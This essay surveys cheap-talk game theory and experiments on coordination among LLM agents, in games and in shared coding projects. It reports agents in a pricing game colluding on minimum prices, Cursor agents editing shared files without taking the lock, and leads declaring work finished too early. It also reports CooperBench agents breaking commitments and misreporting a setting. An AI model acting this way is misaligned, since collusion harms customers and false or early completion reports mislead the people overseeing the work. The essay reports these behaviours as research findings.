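Messages can help agents coordinate without ensuring that they succeed. Suppose two agents want to attend the same concert but have different favourites. Each gets 10 if they meet at its own favourite, 7 if they meet at the other's, and 0 if they don't meet. Without messages, in the equilibrium that treats the two agents alike, each chooses at random, with its own favourite more likely, and they meet 48% of the time. Now suppose both announce a concert simultaneously, go there if they named the same one, and otherwise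 choose at random as before. In the corresponding equilibrium, each announces its own favourite 67% of the time, and they meet 71% of the time. Their average payoff rises from 4.1 to 6.1, compared with 8.5 if they always met.

### Aumann's objection

The stag hunt is the disputed case, because "I will hunt stag" passes one test and fails the other. The game theorist Robert Aumann raised the problem in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) with these payoffs:

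| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Hunting stag is better only if the partner is more than 7/8 likely to do the same. A cautious player who has decided to hunt hare still prefers the partner to hunt stag, since that pays 8 instead of 7. Players therefore have a reason to say "stag" whichever animal they plan to hunt, and Aumann concluded that an agreement to hunt stag gives neither player any information about what the other will do.

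Farrell and Rabin take this argument seriously but suspect that talk would work anyway. A speaker who expects the listener to believe "stag" does best by hunting stag, which yields 9 instead of 8. Whether the message is informative therefore depends on whether players expect it to be, and Charness considers both positions internally consistent. Farrell had suggested in 1988 that Aumann's criticism is compelling if the speaker chooses an action before a message, but much less clearly so if the message comes first.

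Charness tested this with students in Barcelona. In each round, one member of a pair marked a choice on a slip that read "I intend to play [A or B]", and both then chose an action. Across three versions of the stag hunt, senders marked stag on 95% of the slips, and both players chose stag in 86% of pairings. Without messages, both did so in 13% to 21% of pairings, depending on the version. When senders had to choose their action before filling in the slip, the results were closer to what Aumann's argument predicts.

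*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, by Clark and colleagues, gives Aumann more support. In its experiment, both players sent messages. According to Charness, they announced stag 81% of the time but hunted it only 42% of the time, which was still up from 19% without messages. In another version, a hare hunter got the same payoff whatever the partner did, which removed the motive to mislead. Players announced stag about as often (85%) but hunted it 77% of the time. The motive to mislead seems to make messages less effective, but not useless.

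In all the language model experiments described below, the message comes before the action, which is the order that worked well in Barcelona. But an agent that chooses its move in private reasoning before writing to its partner is presumably closer to Aumann's case.

### Promises in a dilemma

In theory, messages should not change how people play a prisoner's dilemma, because each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Charness ran one as a control, and 79% of senders announced that they would cooperate. After such an announcement, only 12% of senders and 10% of receivers cooperated.

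Reviews of human experiments by Sally (1995) and Balliet (2010) conclude that communication raises cooperation even in social dilemmas. Charness's players may have been unusually hard to hold to their messages, since they never spoke and could send only an anonymous mark on a slip of paper. Farrell and Rabin observe that people seem to lie less than game theory predicts.

A dislike of lying can account for both patterns, because it makes lying worth less to the sender than the payoffs in the table indicate. A 1996 model by Hurkens, cited by Charness, implies that players in the stag hunt will coordinate on stag even if sending a false message troubles them only slightly. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, breaking a promise to a cooperator gains 2, so the discomfort has to be worth more than 2 to prevent it. Training could give a language model a similar reluctance to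 break its word, but only experiments can show whether it is strong enough to change the model's choices.

### Small models that alternate

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) reports on 19,200 ten-round games between pairs of agents, which played the prisoner's dilemma, chicken, the stag hunt or harmony. The agents ran on four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In half of the pairs, each agent wrote one sentence before every round without seeing what the other was writing. The agents saw the payoffs, but not the name of the game or the number of rounds.

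Agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Messages also raised joint cooperation in all four games.

| Game | Both cooperate, no messages | Both cooperate, messages | Payoff per round, no messages | Payoff per round, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 42.2% | 72.3% | 2.34 | 2.74 |
| Chicken | 48.3% | 75.3% | 2.25 | 2.81 |
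| Stag hunt | 55.9% | 82.5% | 3.38 | 4.37 |
| Harmony | 57.5% | 83.4% | 3.40 | 4.43 |

When agents could talk, joint cooperation rose by 30 percentage points in the prisoner's dilemma and by 26 points in harmony, where cooperating is always best and agents have no need to promise anything. Incentives cannot have held the agents back in harmony, so the gain in the prisoner's dilemma does not show that talk solves it.

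Two of the models alternated mechanically, which caused much of the problem. Without messages, 91.5% of Qwen 2.5 agents and 83.2% of Granite 3.3 agents switched after every round. Both Qwen agents did so in 591 of 600 harmony games. Random choice can't explain this, because an agent that chose independently each round, with fixed odds, would switch at most half the time on average. Lorè and colleagues suggest that the models may avoid repeating their latest answer, but did not test this.

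Even irrelevant text helped reduce switching. When the researchers replayed Qwen's decisions with different text in the prompt, the partner's message cut the expected rate of switching by 12.9 points, and a few unrelated facts, such as that the sky is blue, cut it by 7.4 points. The message's content still mattered, because presenting the same facts as a message from the partner increased switching by 8.2 points.

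Falcon 3 and Gemma 2 provide a better test because they mostly cooperated in the harmony game without messages (86% and 93% of choices). Messages raised their cooperation rates by 9 and 11 points in the prisoner's dilemma, which looks like a real but modest effect. The rates changed by less than 1.5 points in harmony and the stag hunt, where there was little room for improvement. However, these were repeated games with no announced end, where cooperation can be an equilibrium. Messages may have helped the agents settle on it, so the result doesn't show that messages can overcome the incentives of a single round.

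### Larger models and less predictable effects

*When Numbers Start Talking* tested GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 on the same four games, always pairing two agents that ran the same model. Depending on the condition, the agents exchanged English sentences, lists of ten numbers with no agreed meaning, random numbers or nothing. Each agent had a cooperative or a selfish personality.

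Agents can read and use a message channel without cooperating more because of it. Across 26,880 games, meaningful messages changed the payoffs for most games and models, but in no predictable direction, and they tended to lower cooperation when at least one agent was selfish. Yet in one-round games, the agents' choices depended on numbers that another agent had written but not on random numbers that the researchers had inserted in the same format.

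Messages helped most in a four-agent stag hunt from Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, in which each agent broadcast a single word before choosing. In groups of four different models, cooperation rose from 0% to 96.7%. In groups of two pairs of related models, it rose from 52.2% to 100%, so similar models had some advantage even without messages.

Madmoun and Lahlou also tested messages in a ten-round public goods game in which players could pay to punish one another. The game multiplied contributions to a common pot by either 1.6 or 4.

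| Multiplier | Contributions, no messages | Contributions, messages | Average payoff, no messages | Average payoff, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 48% | 71% | 184.4 | 127.5 |
| 4 | 55% | 100% | 457.9 | 480.0 |

With a multiplier of 1.6, talk raised contributions but left the agents worse off. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that agents who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. With a multiplier of 4, talk brought full cooperation and slightly higher payoffs. This version, which Madmoun and Lahlou describe as high-stakes, also removes the dilemma. Talk therefore raised payoffs only when players lost nothing by contributing. If four players share the pot equally, a player gets back only 0.4 of each token contributed at a multiplier of 1.6, but the whole token at a multiplier of 4.

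### When a speaker lies or a message is missing

Whether one-word messages work in the stag hunt depends on whether agents trust them. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) made one of the four agents always say "stag" but hunt hare. All four must hunt stag to earn 10 each, so one liar makes success impossible. A hare hunter always gets 3, and anyone who hunts stag without the full group gets nothing. The other agents hunted stag 98% of the time in the first round and 43% in the second, but half the time over all five rounds. In one set of models, those that tended to switch to hare permanently earned 2.42 per round, while those that kept trying stag earned 0.45.

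Doubt did almost as much damage as lying. El Mir and colleagues arranged the agents in a ring, so that each could see the messages of two others but not the third. When the instructions mentioned this restriction, all four hunted stag in only 5% of rounds, compared with 70% when everyone could see everything. When the instructions left it out, all four hunted stag in every round. (They also left out the number of players, so agents may not have known that anyone was missing.)

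Messages work best in a stag hunt when everyone knows that everyone has seen them. An agent that trusts the two messages it can see needs only a 30% chance that the agent whose message it can't see will hunt stag, since 0.3 × 10 equals the 3 it would get for hare. But each of its neighbours is also missing a message and may choose hare for that reason. If all three other agents are uncertain and choose independently, each must be about 67% likely to hunt stag for the risk to be worth taking.

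### Copies that defect together

Similar agents can all defect in a repeated dilemma even when they can communicate. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an iterated prisoner's dilemma with communication in which the agents all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time, sharply reducing their rewards. The description is brief, so it is hard to tell what set off the defection. The paper presents the case as a failure caused by conformity, in which agents with similar contexts make the same bad decision.

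Similarity between copies does not reliably produce cooperation. Two copies can just as easily both defect, and a message from a partner that also plans to defect may do nothing to change the outcome.

Anthropic saw the opposite outcome in a pricing game, where three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. The temptation in such a game is to defect by undercutting the others. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without the channel, they still colluded by matching prices on a public listings board. Repeated rounds and visible prices may have been enough to sustain collusion, with messages mainly helping the agents reach it sooner.

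### Changing the incentives instead

Changing the rules of a game can remove the motive to defect where talk cannot. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several such changes in four social dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game, and the traveler's dilemma, in which sellers have a motive to undercut each other's price. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B in every combination, and told each model to maximise its own points.

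In a single round with no added mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected consistently, usually 100% of the time. Tewolde and colleagues left cheap talk out of the comparison because, in theory, defecting remains the dominant choice after any exchange of messages. Their results therefore don't measure how much talk alone would have changed these models' choices.

They tested these mechanisms:

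- **Repetition:** The same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time, and can see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** Players change partners every round but can see a new partner's record. A fuller version also shows how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediation:** Players can hand their decision to a mediator whose rules everyone knows. It can, for example, cooperate for everyone if all players delegate, and otherwise defect for those who do.
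- **Contracts:** Players can agree to binding payments that depend on what each of them does.

In the prisoner's dilemma in *CoopEval*, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Under a contract that requires a lone defector to transfer 2 to the cooperator, the defector ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

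The scores below run from 0%, the payoff if everyone defects, to 100%, the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common over time.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection for high earners |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | not measured |
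| Reputation, fuller record | 23% | not measured |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Reputation did worst, and giving players more information made it slightly less effective. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet. The gap between mediation and contracts arose partly because two weak models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. The gap disappeared once selection had made such models rare.

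Tewolde and colleagues also ran the stag hunt as a comparison, with a best possible payoff of 5. The ranking of mechanisms was almost the reverse of that in the dilemmas. The average payoff was 3.67 with no mechanism, 4.33 with contracts, 4.71 with mediation, 4.79 with repetition, and 4.89 to 4.96 with the two kinds of reputation. Selection for high earners raised the average to 5 even without a mechanism, whereas in the dilemmas it eliminated most of the little cooperation there was. Contracts may have been an unnecessary complication for the weaker models, since players in the stag hunt needed no extra reason to keep an agreement.

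None of these mechanisms guarantees cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues prove that each can make cooperation an equilibrium under the right conditions. Reputation requires the fuller record, and any mechanism with repeated play requires a high enough chance of further rounds. But everyone defecting and rejecting any contract also remains an equilibrium, so the players still have to coordinate on using the mechanism, which makes communication useful again. In the mediation and contract games, each agent proposed a set of rules and then voted on all the proposals. In most of these games, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time. Tewolde and colleagues put only one winning proposal into effect because several similar ones would have left the agents with another severe coordination problem.

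## Splitting coding work among agents with one goal

If ten instances fix bugs for one company and a plan gives each a different bug, then by the deviation test none of them has a reason to break the plan, because duplicated work lowers the payoff they all share. Careless edits that break another instance's code also lower it. An instance could gain from duplicating work or editing carelessly only if the goals changed, for example if the company scored each instance separately.

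Agreeing on a plan is harder than keeping to it. Ten instances can divide ten bugs, one each, in 3,628,800 equally good ways. Computer scientists call this a *dispersion game* because the players do best by spreading out. Copies that reason alike tend to choose the same bugs instead.

### How many bugs ten copies cover

If every instance picks a bug at random, each has a 9/10 chance of missing any particular bug. All ten miss it with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the number of bugs they cover is on average

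$$10 \times (1 - 0.9^{10}) \approx 6.5.$$

If ten instances each independently pick one of ten bugs at random, the chance that they all pick different bugs is only about 0.04%. If they reason identically, they all pick the same bug and cover only one. Even a partial shared preference reduces coverage. If each instance picks the most obvious bug half the time and otherwise chooses evenly among the other nine, the team covers 4.9 bugs on average.

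Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theory of Scene* that when agents choose independently using the same probabilities, they are most likely to all choose differently if every option is equally likely. Equal probabilities also maximise average coverage, so ten such copies can cover at most 6.5 bugs on average in one round. Picking this way is also an equilibrium, because if the other nine do it, every bug is equally likely to be free, and one instance can't improve the result by changing how it chooses.

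The same arithmetic applies to the Kolkata Paise Restaurant problem, in which each restaurant can serve only one customer at a time. If there are as many restaurants as customers, and many of both, random choice fills about 63% of the restaurants. *Statistical Mechanics of Competitive Resource Allocation using Agent-based Models* (2013) describes dictatorship, in which somebody assigns each customer a restaurant, as the most efficient solution.

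A record of finished work helps even when nobody assigns the bugs. If the ten instances can see which bugs are done and each picks at random from the rest, they fix about 9.8 of the ten bugs on average after two rounds, though they write 20 fixes to do it. Instances that reasoned identically would need ten rounds, because they would all pick the same bug each time.

Real copies of a model can behave much more like identical reasoners than like agents choosing at random. In an early version of an Anthropic experiment where agents built a computer game together, 30 agents running one model started at the same time. Each could name its own *branch*, a separate line of changes in the version-control system Git, and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, and over half built either a ray tracer or a self-hosting compiler.

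Giving the copies different titles may not be enough to make them divide the work. Yuan and colleagues had two copies of a model collect eight coloured balls in at most ten steps, without messages. If both copies picked the same ball, it didn't count. With the model's randomness turned off, the pairs never finished, even when one copy was called the "Leader" and the other the "Follower". Yuan and colleagues explain that the titles identified the copies but didn't establish which balls each should take.

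Trying to predict the other copy helped, but agents that had to divide the balls predicted correctly only about 30% of the time. Agents did better when prompted to work out a division of labour from the scene and take the part that matched their title. Across the whole benchmark, which also included targets that the agents had to take together, the success rate was 99.6% with this prompt and 71.1% with prediction.

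Instance numbers can separate the copies if a rule ties each number to a task, such as "instance 3 takes the third bug on the list". Such a rule takes almost no effort, but it works only if all the instances have the same list, and it doesn't help with new tasks that come up during the work.

### Assignment by a lead

A lead agent can divide the work and revise the division as the project changes. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes how this works in the company's coding tool. The lead breaks the job into tasks, records which tasks depend on others, starts the teammates and combines their results. It can assign each task itself or let teammates claim the next free one.

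Each teammate has its own context, so token use grows with the size of the team. Teammates do not inherit the lead's conversation, so the lead has to include any information they need in their instructions. Anthropic recommends three to five teammates for most work, with five or six tasks each. The lead sometimes starts doing the tasks itself instead of waiting for teammates, or decides too early that the team has finished. No teammate can take over as lead.

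On a large project, a single lead can also become a bottleneck. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes how the coding-tool company Cursor split the work between planners and workers. Planners explored the code, created tasks, and could start more planners for particular areas. Each worker completed its assigned task without coordinating with other workers. Hundreds of workers pushed changes to one branch with few conflicts, and in about a week they wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser. Cursor also tried an "integrator" agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts, but Lin reports that it created more bottlenecks than it solved, and the workers could already resolve conflicts themselves.

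Naming a leader does not guarantee a useful division of labour. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, it made little difference whether the prompt gave a group a "CEO" to assign the work, told it which kinds of team to form, or told it only to form teams and work together.

Assigning work in advance can also keep agents from searching the most productive places. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview, with identical prompts and a shared forum, searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned to one part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the group's flaws lay outside the directories assigned to the independent agents, and within those directories the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The two searches had only 12 flaws in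 common. The group did well without assignments partly because each agent could succeed even if others missed flaws.

### Claims and locks

Agents can also divide the work themselves by claiming tasks in a shared record:

1. The record lists each task as free, taken or done.
2. An instance asks to mark a task as taken, on condition that it is still free.
3. The database checks the condition and makes the change as one indivisible step, called a *transaction*. If two instances ask at once, one gets the task and the other has to choose again.
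4. The instance marks the task as done when it finishes.

The third step breaks the symmetry. If ten copies all ask for the same bug, only one gets it, and the other nine then have a reason to choose something else.

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini used Git instead of a database to coordinate the agents. An instance claimed a task by adding a text file named after the task, and if two instances tried to claim the same one, Git forced the second to pick another. With this system and no lead agent, 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000.

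Claims were not enough when the work looked like a single task. When the team tried to compile the Linux kernel, every instance hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini solved this by having an established compiler handle most of the kernel's files, chosen at random. Each instance then tested the team's compiler on a different set of the remaining files and found different bugs.

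A *lock* is a claim that keeps every other agent away, and it keeps blocking them if its holder never releases it. At Cursor, Lin found that agents held locks too long, didn't release them, or failed while holding them. Some changed the shared file without taking the lock. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three and spent most of their time waiting. In Claude Code, teammates sometimes don't mark a finished task as done, which blocks every task that depends on it.

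Cursor then let agents read the record freely and rejected an agent's change only if the record had changed since that agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents began to avoid difficult tasks and make small, safe changes. Lin attributes this to the lack of a hierarchy, since no agent took responsibility for the hard problems.

A *lease* is a lock that expires unless its holder renews it, so a crashed agent can't block a task forever. But a slow agent may return after its lease has expired and overwrite the new holder's work. *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) guards against this with *fencing tokens*, which are numbers that increase with each new lease. The system rejects changes from an agent with an outdated number.

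Even perfect locks don't stop agents from repeating finished work. *Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026) tested this with grite, a tool that stores claims and task records inside Git. The table shows the results for 32 agents.

| | Share of completed work that repeated a finished task | Conflicting edits | Different tasks completed per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 78% | 410 | 2.33 |
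| Locks only | 64% | 138 | 3.84 |
| Locks and a record of finished tasks | 0% | 48 | 8.00 |

A lock prevents two agents from doing a task at the same time. Once the first agent releases the lock, another can take it and repeat the task unless a record shows that the task is finished. In a separate run with heavy competition for tasks, Sarkar also counted cases of *lock starvation*, in which an agent is repeatedly refused a lock. There were 128 cases with locks alone and 12 with the record added.

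Sarkar's agents were simple scripts that worked on abstract tasks, so the study demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how often language models repeat work. The scripts also always reported what they had finished, which Claude Code teammates sometimes fail to do.

### Merge conflicts and conflicts of interest

Even agents with different tasks have to combine their changes. Each typically works on its own branch and then opens a *pull request*, a proposal to merge the branch into the main version. To merge two branches, Git compares both with their last common version. If only one branch changed a passage, Git uses that change. If both changed it in different ways, Git reports a merge conflict, and somebody has to decide what the combined code should be.

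A merge conflict is a technical event that two instances with exactly the same goal can cause. It differs from a conflict of interest, which can exist even if every merge is clean, as when two users want the same program written in different languages.

Many merge conflicts need little judgement to resolve. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026) examined 1,469 conflicting passages from real pull requests by coding agents. In 76% of them, the resolution was one side's version or a simple combination of both. The agents on Carlini's compiler team also had frequent merge conflicts and resolved them without help.

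Duplicated work, however, often causes no merge conflict, because two agents can fix the same bug in different places and Git will accept both fixes. Subramanian and colleagues found that about 80% of 6,945 pairs of pull requests with nearly identical titles had no file in common.

### Separate files

The simplest way to reduce merge conflicts is to give each agent its own files. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of people who run several coding agents at once, 11 of 14 participants split code and tasks so that agents would not touch each other's work. One participant who had let agents' work overlap found that reconciling the differences took longer than doing the tasks one at a time.

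Two pull requests can conflict even when they edit different files. Subramanian and colleagues tested 715 pairs of pull requests, 600 of them from the same coding product, and found 167 merge conflicts. In 79 of these (47%), the two pull requests had edited entirely different files.

These conflicts usually arise because the branches started from different versions of the project. Suppose one agent starts on Monday and edits file A. On Tuesday somebody else changes file A in the main version, and on Wednesday a second agent starts from there and edits only file B. When Git compares the two branches with Monday's version, file A has changed on both. Subramanian and colleagues could rebuild 48 of the 79 pairs from a common starting point, and all 48 then merged cleanly. Regular updates from the main version should therefore prevent many of these conflicts. A typical check for conflicts took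 0.02 seconds, so a team of ten could test all 45 pairs of branches in seconds.

Anthropic varied the model in its game-building experiment and found that agents can avoid merge conflicts by hardly working together. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours, a forum and a shared repository. Anthropic measured the fraction of pull requests that the agents merged and how much of the code in each agent's files came from other agents.

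Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents worked on the same files but merged few of their changes. In groups of 80, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, and often abandoned those that conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their pull requests, but each agent mostly kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their work. The games the agents built were poor whichever model was used, so a high merge rate is not evidence of a good product.

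Agents that keep to their own files can also easily duplicate each other's code. Carlini found that agents on the compiler team often reimplemented existing functions, and assigned one agent to combine the duplicates.

### Planning the edits in advance

A planner can look for clashes before anybody writes code. Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, describes one that works as follows:

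1. Each task comes with a list of the files it will change and the parts of other agents' code it relies on.
2. The planner gives each disputed file to one owner and groups the tasks so that those running together have no files in common.
3. If one task changes something that another relies on, the change merges first.
4. Before starting, each agent learns which files it may edit and what will change around it.

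Muku compared the planner against no coordination and against a system that warned agents about another agent's edits. The benchmark, NP-Bench, used nine scripted scenarios and a test with live agents. In the live test, one agent renamed an invoice field and changed its unit from dollars to cents, while another wrote code that used the field. The two changes merged without a conflict, but the program was wrong unless the second agent had adapted its code to the change.

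| Clean, working result | No coordination | Warnings | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted scenarios | 1 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Live, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Live, GPT-5-Codex | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Live, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

In the scripted scenarios, merge conflicts fell from 13 to 12 with warnings and to none with a plan. Warnings worked as well as planning when one task followed another, but when agents worked at the same time, the warning arrived after the conflicting edit.

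A late but detailed warning might also have worked in the live test. The warnings used were deliberately vague. From them, the second agent learned only that a colleague might be editing something, while the plan gave it the new field's name and unit. Muku also wrote the lists of files by hand, whereas real agents would have to predict them. In a separate test, none of five agents edited a file that the plan had put off limits.

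The main drawback of planning is delay. Subramanian and colleagues replayed the history of 97 repositories with 19,397 pull requests to see how long the work would have taken under different schedules. Running the pull requests one at a time removed every case in which two agents edited the same file at once, but typically added 167% to the total time. Delaying only those that looked likely to overlap removed 92% of the cases and added 65%. A scheduler with perfect foresight would have removed them all and added 33%.

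A cautious planner can prevent any work from running in parallel. Nikolaev had agents declare their edits in advance on six pairs of coding tasks. All six pairs passed their tests, but the system ran every pair in sequence. When agents could instead acquire some files as they needed them, half of the pairs started in parallel and three passed, compared with two without coordination. Running every pair in sequence without declarations should have been just as safe, but only four passed, so six pairs are too few to rank the methods.

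### A thousand agents and a shared database

The largest of these teams combined several of the devices. In the November 2026 Fermat run, Martin and colleagues gave one lead and 999 helpers 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself. With almost 17 agents per statement, the lead had to split the problem into smaller parts. Each agent worked on its own branch and submitted proofs to the main one, where a grader checked them. The agents claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work in a database, chosen partly because its transactions could handle 1,000 agents writing at once.

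The team of 1,000 agents finished in 28.7 hours. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes an earlier effort in which dozens of agents took 11 days and produced 13 million lines of proof. That effort's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. They recovered after moving to a platform with a shared graph, which showed how each statement depended on smaller ones and which pieces were ready to work on. The 1,000 agents worked without that platform, used a third as many output tokens and wrote a proof one-seventh as long.

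The run shows that a lead and a general-purpose database can keep 1,000 copies productive on a task that divides well. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the database, because the team also had a newer model and 47 proved results from the earlier effort, and Martin and colleagues do not describe a comparison run without the database. When all the agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart because they ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

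## Why agents with compatible goals still fail to coordinate

In experiments, pairs of coding agents often discuss the right problem, and sometimes agree on a solution, but still produce code that doesn't work. The theory of cheap talk suggests that messages should be enough for agents with compatible goals to coordinate, even without a lead agent or a shared record, either of which can keep them from interfering with one another's work. Neither agent gains by lying about its plans or by abandoning an agreed design.

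### Agreeing where to edit but not what to build

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tested pairs of agents on 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same program. The agents saw only their own feature, worked on separate copies of the code and could message each other at any time. A pair succeeded if the merged code passed the tests for both features. The researchers wrote a joint solution for every set of features, so both agents could always succeed. In 77% of tasks, however, the separate reference solutions for the two features clashed.

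| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, messages | Two agents, no messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 27% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 15% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 15% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 6% | 5% | 3% |

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which had no significant effect on success but did reduce merge conflicts. With GPT-5, an ordinary Git merge produced working code in 20% of tasks when the agents could exchange messages and 14% when they could not. This difference disappeared when automatic tools resolved the conflicts, so the messages had mostly prevented conflicts that software could repair.

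Khatua and colleagues explain that the agents agreed on where each would edit but seldom on what the code should do. In one task, two agents each had to add an option to a function that groups the items in a list. They exchanged ten messages, totalling over 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers. One option controlled whether the function treated "CA" and "ca" as different, and it was supposed to be off by default. The second agent reported that it was on, and neither agent noticed the mistake.

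The researchers read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42% of them, an agent had heard what its partner was doing but worked as if the partner's code would not exist. In 32%, an agent broke a commitment, and in the remaining 26%, communication failed, for example because an agent didn't answer a direct question.

One pair agreed in advance where the second agent's filters would go. The first agent said it would mark the place with a comment in the code and asked its partner to insert the filters immediately after it. The partner acknowledged the plan but connected its filters in a different way, and the merged program then rejected the partner's new setting. Breaking the agreement ruined the partner's own feature, so self-interest cannot explain it.

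Khatua and colleagues suggest that training may contribute to such failures by teaching models to distrust claims they cannot check. An agent working on a separate copy has to rely on its partner's account of what the other copy contains. Success also fell as groups grew, from 69% with two agents to 30% with four on a subset of 46 tasks.

The models in these tests are now old, and newer ones seem to coordinate better in some settings. In *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests planning by teams of simulated robots, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 performed fairly steadily as teams grew from two agents to four, while weaker models declined more sharply. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), agents running the most capable models set records in two cooperative games, Overcooked V2 and Yokai, but fell short of specialised methods on two of three measures in the card game Hanabi.

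### Two developers whose requests can both be met

The *CooperBench* agents knew about each other and had instructions to coordinate. Agents working for different developers may have neither advantage. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ParallACT to study such agents. The benchmark contains 155 tasks in which two agents receive separate requests about one codebase.

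In the 70 "complementary" tasks, the two agents' code has to fit together, which fails if, for example, one agent's function returns a list and the other's code requires a dictionary. In the 85 "contradictory" tasks, both agents need to change the same code, and combining two independent solutions fails. Despite the name, a single piece of code can satisfy both requests. In one task, the first developer wants stricter rules for variable names, and the second wants the same function to accept several names joined by dots. The function can do both by splitting the text at the dots and applying the stricter rules to each part.

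Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 85 of the 155 tasks, 50 contradictory and 35 complementary. Three open-weight models, each running in two coding tools, attempted all 155. The table shows how often the final code satisfied both requests. For agents working in parallel, a task counted as solved if any of three ways of merging their code worked.

| Arrangement | Opus 4.8, contradictory | Opus 4.8, complementary | Open-weight average, contradictory | Open-weight average, complementary |
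|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 60% | 72% |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 19% | 53% |
| Aware of each other, no messages | 26% | 60% | 19% | 58% |
| Messages at any time | 20% | 63% | 24% | 66% |
| Messages at set checkpoints | 22% | 71% | 27% | 64% |
| Messages, plus the other's request | 56% | 83% | 48% | 71% |
| One agent after the other | 54% | 77% | 60% | 71% |
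| Four alternating turns | 50% | 80% | 52% | 70% |

Knowing about the other agent did not significantly change Opus 4.8's scores. The message channel in the table was a shared file. Giving each agent its own inbox instead, and telling it to exchange plans at set checkpoints, raised Opus 4.8's scores to 32% and 77%. On contradictory tasks, this setup used more than twice as many tokens, weighted by price, as one agent given both requests.

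When two unaware Opus 4.8 agents could each run the tests for their own request, each agent's code passed its own tests in 98% of contradictory tasks, but the combined code passed in only 38%. A single agent with both requests and both sets of tests succeeded in 98%, so lack of coding ability was not the main obstacle.

Agents read many messages too late or not at all. Most agents sent a message before they started editing, but recipients never read about a third of messages and read less than a quarter before making their own first edit. Agents mainly checked for messages at the start and end of their work. Late reading can't fully explain the failures, though, because in *CooperBench* each message appeared automatically in the recipient's next step, and messages still did not raise the success rate.

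Agents often wrote conflicting code even after agreeing on a design. When agents could exchange messages but did not know each other's requests, 59% of conversations about contradictory tasks reached a concrete agreement. The code still conflicted in 61% of those runs, often because both agents had edited the same function. Differences in variable names or quotation marks could cause a conflict even when both agents were implementing the same design.

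The agents often failed to decide who would edit the disputed code. When they knew each other's requests, they named an owner for that code in 85% of conversations about contradictory tasks, and conflicts fell from about two thirds of runs to less than a fifth. Runs with a named owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest. In 15% of conversations, one agent took on both requests and the other withdrew, which would be a poor solution for a large company.

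Taking turns recovered most of the lost performance without any messages, because the second agent could see and build on the first one's code. It used about as many tokens as working in parallel. Additional turns used more tokens without a significant improvement. The main drawback is the delay, since the last of 100 agents would have to wait for 99 others.

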